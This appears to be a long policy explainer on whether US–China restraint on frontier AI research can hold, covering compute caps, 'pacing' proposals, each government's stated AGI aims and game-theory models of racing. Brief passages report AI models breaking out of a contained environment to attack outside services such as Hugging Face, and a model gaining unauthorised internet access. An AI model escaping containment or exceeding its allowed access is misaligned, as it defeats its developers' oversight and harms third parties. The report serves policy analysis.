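# Can international restraint on AI research hold when a major power openly pursues AGI?

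## What would it mean to restrain AI research internationally?

International restraint on artificial intelligence (AI) research means a deliberate limit, shared by several countries, on the pace, scale or kind of work that goes into the most capable AI systems. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many versions, from voluntary promises to a worldwide ban. Nearly all of them face the objection that a rival power will carry on and the countries that held back will only have lost ground. The rivals are usually the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, place most frontier development in those two countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt, and their draft treaty is among the most detailed proposals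 of its kind.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, which would matter in a treaty. Scher and colleagues define AGI as human-level performance in all cognitive domains. A system could fall short of that definition and still do most office work better than people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

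A political agreement has made that last word ambiguous. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced that President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). American officials who speak of SI therefore mean AI in general, including systems already on sale.

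Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their more capable successors. In its complete form, people are no longer involved. It is unclear how near this is. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found real progress in automating the engineering side of AI research, but thinner evidence on the judgement needed to choose good experiments. It found less agreement on whether automation has sped up AI progress as a whole. Benchmark results from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, show its recent models improving at a faster rate, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Even complete automation might only keep the present trend going.

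Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI, and also the amount of calculation they do. Engineers measure that calculation in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic. Most proposals for a hard limit start with compute because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to find and count. Chips are physical goods, unlike algorithms, which can be sent by email. Scher and colleagues point out that the relevant chips are expensive and specialised, that frontier development needs thousands of them, and that their supply chain is concentrated. Their draft would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect hobbyists or most university groups.

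Limits on compute are still imperfect, because algorithms and training data improve. The same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research into algorithms, which is much harder to observe than a building full of chips.

### From a company's promise to a ban

The weakest form of restraint is a promise a company makes on its own, because the company can reverse it without anyone else's agreement. For example, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

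A shared norm is a little more demanding, because other parties come to expect the behaviour. For example, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The next step is incident notification, in which governments warn each other when an AI system has done something dangerous. Like a shared norm, it doesn't slow anyone's research. The United States and China agreed in September to open a channel for it.

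An agreement to test models before release would be the first step that constrains developers to some degree. The United States and China have not agreed to this. Ahead of talks in Shenzhen in November, Bessent expected them to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could do that without either promising to run the other's tests. A proposal for national legislation goes further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law under which government bodies or licensed auditors test frontier models and the authorities can block a release, or even a training run, if the risk to society is unacceptable. This is one of his five principles for legislation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

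A cap on training compute limits the research itself. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The cap is severe, and they estimate that two existing models exceeded it, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 taking about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system, and they consider setting the cap too high far worse than setting it too low.

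Under a verified pause, the parties stop advancing frontier capability for a time, and each can check that the others have stopped. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed a somewhat less strict measure, a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* describes. The strictest option is a ban, such as the prohibition on developing superintelligence that tens of thousands of people called for in a statement in late 2025. The signatories would lift the ban once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

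"Pacing", the word that dominated the debate in 2026, fits nowhere exactly on this scale. It means developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible, without stopping, and people have filled it with quite different contents:

- IFP would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. Above a threshold, chips and staff would move to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP accepts that AI might still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today.
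- Amodei would have developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposes limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, with proof of adequate safeguards at each step up. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company would set the steps partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text.

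Two people can both support pacing, then, and disagree about whether AI should slow down at all compared with its present speed.

### Norms, treaties and the object of restraint

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not it is backed by law. A state that breaks one damages its reputation or finds that others stop observing it too. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. It can define terms, set up inspections and specify how a party may leave. A treaty without inspections may restrain states less than a norm that both sides find useful, and a norm is much quicker to agree on. The understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it, is a norm because it sets out how both governments should behave but provides for no inspections or penalties.

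Restraint can also apply to research, deployment or military use. Limits on research cover training new models and developing better methods. Limits on deployment cover what a developer may release or sell, and limits on military use cover what armed forces may do with a system. A developer can use a model it withholds from the public to build the next one, which is why Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model and when it starts using one internally, as well as before release. Restraint on research can leave deployment almost untouched. Scher and colleagues would keep current AI applications available, and IFP would push resources toward them.

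Military limits have even less to do with research. Bessent said that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. A government can sincerely promise to keep a person in charge of launching an attack while funding the fastest AI programme it can manage, so observers can infer very little about its restraint on research from its restraint on military use.

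### What restraint might prevent, and what it would delay

Supporters of restraint worry most about loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and the developers cannot stop them. Scher and colleagues trace this danger to how the systems are trained. Training automatically sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights, and engineers cannot read them to learn why a model made a particular choice or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Small failures have already happened. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such failures are far from the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and estimates of how likely that is are opinions. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at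 least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. IFP, which is more cautious than Scher and colleagues, calls the risks of automated AI research hard to evaluate on existing evidence but plausible enough to prepare for.

People can misuse an AI that follows instructions. IFP cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and answered questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures better than human virologists. The fear is that in some fields, a new capability will enable attacks months before a vaccine or software patch is available. Faster AI progress would leave less time to prepare.

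Relations between states could suffer as well. Scher and colleagues argue that a country would have a reason to strike first if AI threatened to cancel out its nuclear deterrent. A crisis could also begin by accident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives the example of an autonomous system that sets off a cyberattack neither government intended.

Restraint would also postpone the benefits of AI. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that SI was the greatest technological change since the industrial revolution, almost entirely good with some bad elements, and that the United States would allow no global regulation to hold it back (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). People who take the risks more seriously than he does also argue for its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes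 that he left biology for AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to find treatments for disease. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats human empowerment as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

Scher and colleagues, who advocate a halt, acknowledge that their plan would give up useful capabilities and the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, burden industry and financial markets, and open some routes to authoritarian abuse. They still support it because they think racing is worse.

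The dispute depends largely on how long it would take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes safe AI is possible and partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build very capable AI first. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If Amodei is right about the difficulty, a country could perhaps do the necessary work within its own lead, without a rival's consent, whereas on Lifland's estimate a country that slowed down alone would use up its lead before finishing the work.

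### When restraint "holds"

Restraint holds if the states that matter take part and comply, and if they detect any violation and respond before it decides the outcome.

Which states need to take part depends on how long the restraint has to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only the United States and China would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Two members may therefore be enough for a short pause but would be too few for a ten-year one.

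Governments can comply with an agreement only if its rules are clear enough to break. The incident channel still needs a lot of work to reach that point. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Until they do, no one can judge whether either government is keeping the agreement.

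The third test is whether the other parties can discover a violation and respond effectively before the violator gains a decisive advantage. Suppose a secret project needs twelve months to reach that point. If the others discover it in the fourth month, they have eight months to protest, impose sanctions or restart their own programmes. If they discover it in the eleventh, they have one month, which may be too little. Restraint can therefore survive some cheating if it is caught and answered in time. But restraint can also collapse when nobody has cheated, if a party that cannot see what its rival is doing assumes the worst and quits.

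The tests matter more for some forms of restraint than for others. A channel for reporting incidents would lose some credibility if a report were late or missing, but it would survive. A ban on superintelligence might not survive a single successful violation, since its supporters believe that building even one such system anywhere could have irreversible consequences.

### Why 2026

International restraint on AI research became a pressing question in 2026 because AI began to do parts of the research that produces better AI, and the people closest to that work started asking for ways to slow it. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained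 unauthorised internet access, and the US and China agreed to a dialogue on AI. On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on technology they were still racing to build.

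## Which governments are openly pursuing AGI?

People who object to restraint because a rival would carry on are making a claim about what that rival is trying to build. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports that many people who defend American strategy to him on these grounds first say they are not experts on China.

People often confuse what a government declares, what companies in its country say they want, and where the money and chips go. A government can say nothing about AGI while domestic firms spend heavily to reach it, and a provincial official can put AGI into the title of a plan that mostly funds factory software. If "openly pursuing AGI" means having a national goal with a date and a budget, neither the American plan of 2025 nor the Chinese central government documents that analysts usually cite would qualify. Beijing's city government has made the clearest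 official commitment to AGI by name.

### The United States

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Its goal is "global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will win because the rest of the world will build on its chips, models and standards. The administration promised lighter regulation, quicker permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and tighter enforcement of the controls that keep advanced chips from rivals. The plan set no target for AGI. An administration that followed it would want the best models in the world, but could claim to have won with models well short of AGI.

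In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose recommendations to Congress are not binding, called for a federal "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and acquire AGI. The English translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an essay from the Chinese army's newspaper, quotes the recommendation as a sign that Washington increasingly treats advanced AI as a strategic imperative, often citing China as the reason to race. Trump's Genesis Mission, which he launched by executive order in November 2025, was also likened to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI and the Energy Department's data and supercomputers.

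Trump's own statements in the autumn of 2026 are harder to interpret, partly because he now says "SI" for AI in general. His praise of SI in Shenzhen therefore reveals little about whether he wants superintelligence. He has clearly opposed slowing down. He refused global regulation, rejected the slowdown that the heads of American AI companies had asked for, and puts keeping the lead over China first, according to Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian regional report. Yet on 20 November, the day after he met Xi, he said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), collects these remarks, including Trump's worry that superintelligence "may be too super". China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little.

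The only guardrail given any substance so far, human involvement in military decisions, is compatible with his refusal to slow down, but limits on training would not be.

In one respect, his administration has restricted AI more than his speeches suggest. The White House feared the damage that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could do in cyberattacks, which led to a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models", a phrase quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The regime limits deployment but leaves research largely untouched.

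American companies are more open than their government about pursuing superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the company was before anything else a superintelligence research company, and that summer Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability. He wanted the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, and he thought a good outcome probably required every company to change course. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by demanding that Congress pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Some American legislators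 therefore oppose a race, but they don't set policy.

Money and chips are the clearest part of the American record. Private companies own most of the chips used to train American frontier models. Stargate, which Trump presented in January 2025, was a plan to build up to $500 billion of data centres for OpenAI with money from SoftBank, OpenAI and other investors. The government provides permits and export controls, and refuses to regulate the pace of development. It has little need for its own AGI programme while several companies are running theirs. A Chinese official who ignored the Action Plan and looked only at spending and construction could reasonably conclude that the United States was pursuing AGI as hard as it could.

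### What Beijing has declared

Chinese AI policy still builds on the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Its research goals include "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and AI with strong powers of generalisation, as translated in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. The Chinese term translated as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean general-purpose AI. Much of the argument about Beijing's aims depends on which translation is used, because a general-purpose model may be no more than a chatbot that can handle many subjects.

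In October 2018 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders. He urged scientists to explore uncharted areas at the frontier and called AI a strategic lever in global technological competition, but didn't use the term AGI. The Politburo did use it in April 2023, when its members agreed to attach importance to developing *tongyong* AI and to preventing risks. Xi's second study session on AI came in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 model had persuaded many people that a Chinese company could work near the frontier. He told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and asked for advances in basic theory and for AI hardware and software under China's own control. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, reviews both sessions in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*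 (2026) and stresses that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic question.

The plans that carry out these instructions are mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). The initiative also calls for foundation models for science and new AI-driven research methods.

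The outline of China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) keeps the AI+ label. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, quotes a passage in which the planners propose to use the country's abundant data, complete industrial system and wide range of uses, to speed up innovation in digital and intelligent technology, and to extend AI+ for economic growth and better government. The passage doesn't mention AGI. Yang himself writes in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* that the AI people really want is a technical system that extends human abilities, not another "mind" independent of them. He classes AI, in Marxist terms, as a new tool of production.

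Local officials have used the term "AGI" more openly. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with funding and support from the city and the science ministry. It was set up to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In May 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through systems modelled on the brain and through embodied AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot. The measures also covered pooled computing power, open training data and platforms for evaluating AGI. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a list of AGI subfields it wanted researchers to work on.

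Elsewhere the label covers more ordinary things. Inner Mongolia and Anhui each hosted a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" in the winter of 2023, and Anhui offered some winners provincial subsidies if they settled there. These competitions look more like regional economic promotion than an attempt to match the human mind. The essay by Rong and Hu shows that Chinese military writers were thinking about AGI and war by January 2025, but military writers would do that whether or not anyone had a programme to build it.

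### What Chinese laboratories want, and what they have to work with

Chinese executives sound much more like American executives on AGI than Chinese government planners do. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, plans to spend the proceeds of its domestic share listing on its own AGI effort. Its co-founder Tang Jie told Elon Musk in June 2026 that China would have a model that matched Mythos before the end of the year.

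Chen Deli of DeepSeek went further at a conference in November 2025, saying that one could even say the measure of the AI revolution's success was replacing the overwhelming majority of jobs. He was warning that this would shake society to its foundations, but the goal he described is close to AGI.

Some Chinese AI companies also talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs, who reports both remarks, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, and suspects that this affects how they think about risk. Wu's talk of superintelligence doesn't fit that impression well, unless it was mainly a slogan for investors.

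The industry has doubters too, including Wang, a senior expert at Tencent's research institute who wrote *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*. The essay's translator fears that China will suffer the consequences of a race it didn't start, because the story of a single race has already become reality.

The supply of chips limits what any of these ambitions can achieve. At AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing in January 2026, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, Lin Junyang, said that American compute might exceed China's by ten to a hundred times. He added that American laboratories could use much of theirs for research on the next generation, while serving existing customers took up most of what Chinese teams had. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates the discussion. If Lin is right, a Chinese company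 can sincerely want AGI and still use most of its chips for other work.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent named production capacity as the main bottleneck, especially lithography (the printing of circuits onto chips), along with weak software. He considered the shortage of people willing to take very risky bets more important. Once someone has shown that a method works, he said, Chinese teams are confident of reproducing it within months, using very few chips. Fewer of them will work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. Yang also admits in *Red Flag Manuscripts* that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and has a habit of "follow-up" innovation along tracks that others have opened. If Yao and Yang are right, Chinese laboratories are pursuing AGI partly by following American ones, so an American slowdown would probably slow them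 too, though nobody can say by how much.

The Chinese state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn the results into products at scale. Official media mainly advertise achievements in adoption. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, from August 2026, gives an adoption rate above 30% among larger manufacturers and more than 600 million users of generative AI. But the same article leads with Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, presented as the largest open-source model in the world, so officials also take pride in frontier models.

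### The *Qiushi* article

Four days before Trump spoke of joint guardrails, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is looser than the English one, and some Chinese readers take it to mean only a burst of intelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs.

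In April 2026, economics editors at the Chinese Communist Party journal *Qiushi* described AI as a contest for position. Their article, *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), places China in the "first tier" of global AI at a critical window for development, and does not call for a slowdown. It can be read as the journal's own view, but whether it signals policy is disputed. *Qiushi* prints Xi's speeches, which are policy, but also essays by officials and scholars that commit the leadership to much less.

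Similar warnings had appeared earlier. In February 2026 the *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about scientists' call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The English version appeared as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published a long commentary, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). Zhong described the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine given the single goal of making paper clips turns the whole Earth into them, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control entirely. Zhong wrote that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, but that the remedy was to govern AI better during its development, never to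 refuse to develop it. Zhong partly blamed the incident on the American preference for letting the market lead.

The November article, which appeared in the print journal, gives a more severe warning than Zhong's commentary because it discusses human survival and not just an accident at an American company. Its practical conclusion is the same. Senior officials have also described the danger differently. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an assessment of AI risks that focused on hostile forces, deepfakes, foreign intelligence agencies, and countries that might use their advantage in AI to monopolise industry standards. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* sums up his concerns as political control, technological sovereignty and strategic rivalry. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow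 development*, adds that Chen's list of six principal risks included a threat to the security of the political regime.

Chinese insiders' behavior after the *Qiushi* article came out is probably better evidence than its wording. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development came before everything else and that vague worries were no reason to hold AI back. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he made an exception for systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals, which regulators could restrict. Gao evidently didn't read the article as announcing a slowdown. But his exception covers roughly the systems the article warned about, and it leaves room for a narrow restriction that its Chinese supporters wouldn't have to call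 a pause.

### Two readings of the same record

The Jamestown analysis concludes that AGI is now a top-priority project of the Chinese leadership. It treats the 2017 plan as the origin of the goal, Xi's 2018 speech as the order to pursue it, the local programmes as trials, and the events of 2025 as AGI's entry into national strategy. On this reading, frontier research and deployment across the economy are two parts of one policy. Deployment brings in money and legitimacy, which support the research, and the research would give China AGI under its own control. If the analysis is right, an observer who sees only the deployment would badly underestimate Beijing's pursuit of AGI.

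Some of this evidence is solid. The Beijing institute exists to build general intelligence and has the backing of central ministries, and the city's measures treat AGI as something policy can achieve. The evidence about the national leadership is weaker. The analysis concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018 but infers that his instructions "presupposed" the ambition, which could be inferred from almost any speech in favour of basic research. It also cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, where officials called for coordination between general-purpose models and models built for particular industries. Those are two kinds of product, and a call to coordinate them is little evidence of an interest in AGI. The analysis also uses Wu's remark about superintelligence to show how the Party-state thinks, though the remark is evidence of what Alibaba wants.

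Kristy Loke and Kyle Chan, who both study Chinese AI policy, argue that Beijing's goal is to spread AI through ordinary industries and services, and that American companies are racing only one another to AGI. The best support for this view is the AI+ programme, because its numerical targets measure adoption and Chinese officials are held accountable for the targets they are given. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng makes a similar argument. He contrasts an American quest for "the singularity", the moment when machines transcend human abilities, with a pragmatic Chinese preference for specialised systems that cover their costs. He says China gains influence by giving developers abroad open models to build on. He is recommending that strategy as well as describing it, so his essay is weaker evidence of what the leadership has decided.

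The view that China's government is prioritising the spread of AI over AGI also has gaps. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI, so people who hold this view must discount those statements or treat the companies' aims as irrelevant to the state's. The government's adoption targets would not reveal a secret AGI programme. The view also formed before the leading laboratories began to talk about models that train themselves, so it may have been right in 2025 but now be going out of date.

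Everyone in this dispute accepts that Beijing wants AI throughout its economy, and the Jamestown analysis covers this at length. They disagree about what the leadership would do if it had to choose between that goal and AGI, for instance because the same scarce chips could either serve factories or train a much larger model. The answer would affect how much Beijing gives up in any agreement. A government that wants diffusion could accept a limit on frontier training fairly easily, provided that it could go on deploying existing systems. The same limit would require a government that wants AGI under its own control to give up its main goal. Even if Beijing prefers diffusion, it would have to restrain companies whose founders openly want AGI.

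It would therefore be strong evidence for the Jamestown reading if the central government pooled chips for one or two laboratories at the expense of everyone else. But in September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. This is evidence against the Jamestown reading, because a government that believed AGI was decisive and a few years off probably wouldn't turn away computing power. The order could still fit that reading if Xi wants AGI on Chinese hardware and is prepared to wait for it, but then China wouldn't be racing in the sense that worries Washington.

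A central government document that set a milestone and a budget for AGI would be stronger evidence that the government is pursuing it than any number of local competitions. A Politburo statement that mentioned the "intelligence explosion" would also be stronger evidence, though it would show more about how seriously the leaders take the danger than about whether they want the technology.

The first Chinese model with the abilities of Mythos should provide another test of Beijing's intentions. ChinaTalk outlines three possible outcomes: the developer releases it freely like any other model, the authorities give it first to ministries and trusted companies, or laboratories and government offices keep it secret and the public hears only rumours. Free release would fit a policy of diffusion. Secrecy would suggest that Beijing had begun to treat frontier AI as a strategic weapon. Giving ministries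 and trusted companies early access would be hard to interpret, because fear of cyberattacks could explain it just as well as a race for AGI, and in July 2026 Chinese regulators were already considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced models.

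## Does one country's pursuit of AGI force others to race?

American planners can't be sure whether Beijing wants AGI or mostly wants AI in its factories, and Chinese planners have similar doubts about Washington. This uncertainty can lead to what political scientists call the security dilemma. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm in response, and the first state ends up much poorer and no safer than before. This can happen even when nobody wants a conflict, because each government can see the other's strength but has to guess at its intentions.

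AI makes it harder to guess a rival's intentions because the same chips and models can serve a hospital or an army. The White House probably chose "global dominance" for an American audience, and Xi was addressing the Politburo when he asked it to "win the advantage", but people in Beijing and Washington read each other's statements.

The security dilemma explains why states may race when they would rather not, but it doesn't show that they must. Whether they must depends largely on whether a country would still want to race if it knew its rival was holding back.

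### Two games

In both games below, countries A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. Each pair of numbers gives A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to rank the outcomes, so their exact sizes matter little.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
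|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. People who think a race is inevitable usually have something like this in mind. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, quotes one of them as saying "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," but disputes the view.

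In the stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, both countries prefer joint restraint to any other outcome. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too (a payoff of 5 against 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 against 0). Joint restraint and a race are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is greater than one in three.

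Suppose B's leader openly declares a national drive for AGI. In the prisoner's dilemma, this doesn't affect A's choice, because A was going to race anyway. In the stag hunt, it can lead A to race. If A had thought B was 60% likely to hold back, holding back was worth 3 to A and racing 2.2. If the declaration lowers that estimate to 20%, holding back is worth 1 and racing 1.4. A then races, even though its preferences haven't changed and B's leader may only have wanted to impress voters.

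Declarations by companies can have a similar effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a moratorium by citing the head of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The think tank treated the company's plan as China's and concluded that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

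A promise of restraint could in principle raise A's estimate again, but a government that breaks a public promise loses only some credibility, which may not deter it when the potential gain is this large.

### How fear of catastrophe changes the game

Roussel and colleagues built a model in which fear of a shared catastrophe turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

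In the model, two countries each choose to race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A pause only delays the technology, which one of them eventually gets. A country that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1. In the harshest version, coming second is worth nothing even if the winner's system is safe. C is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is, so C = 3 means a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

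For two equally capable countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the formulas give these payoffs:

| | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Pause while the rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Confidence in the rival's restraint that makes a pause worthwhile | none suffices | 79% | 48% | 20% |

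At C = 1 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by racing, whatever the other does. At about C = 1.6 the game becomes a stag hunt. A country racing alone would still win about 82% of the time, but it now considers victory too dangerous to race while its rival pauses. Above about C = 8.9, each country would pause even if it knew the other was racing.

A higher estimate of the probability of catastrophe has the same effect as a higher cost. If C stays at 1 and racing brings the same gain in speed, the game changes once both countries estimate that a winner who raced has about a 19% chance of losing control, rather than 15%.

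The bottom row of the table matters most for diplomacy. Two moderately afraid governments would each need to be almost 80% sure that the other is holding back, which would take very good inspections, while 20% could be enough for two terrified governments.

The threshold depends on the loser's payoff as well as on fear. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, perhaps because the winner shares medicines or trades normally, the game changes at about C = 0.8. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause more attractive.

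A country's incentive to race also depends on whether it is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both countries behaved alike. It would accept a joint pause at about C = 0.4, while the follower would want to keep racing until C reached about 2.8. A follower has to be more worried than a leader before it stops, because a pause tends to lock in its second place. If the leader's chance is 90%, it pauses whatever the follower does when C is between roughly 1 and 3.7. It would still win about two times in three while taking full precautions against a reckless follower. A rival's pursuit of superintelligence therefore doesn't force a country to race if that country is far enough ahead and worried enough.

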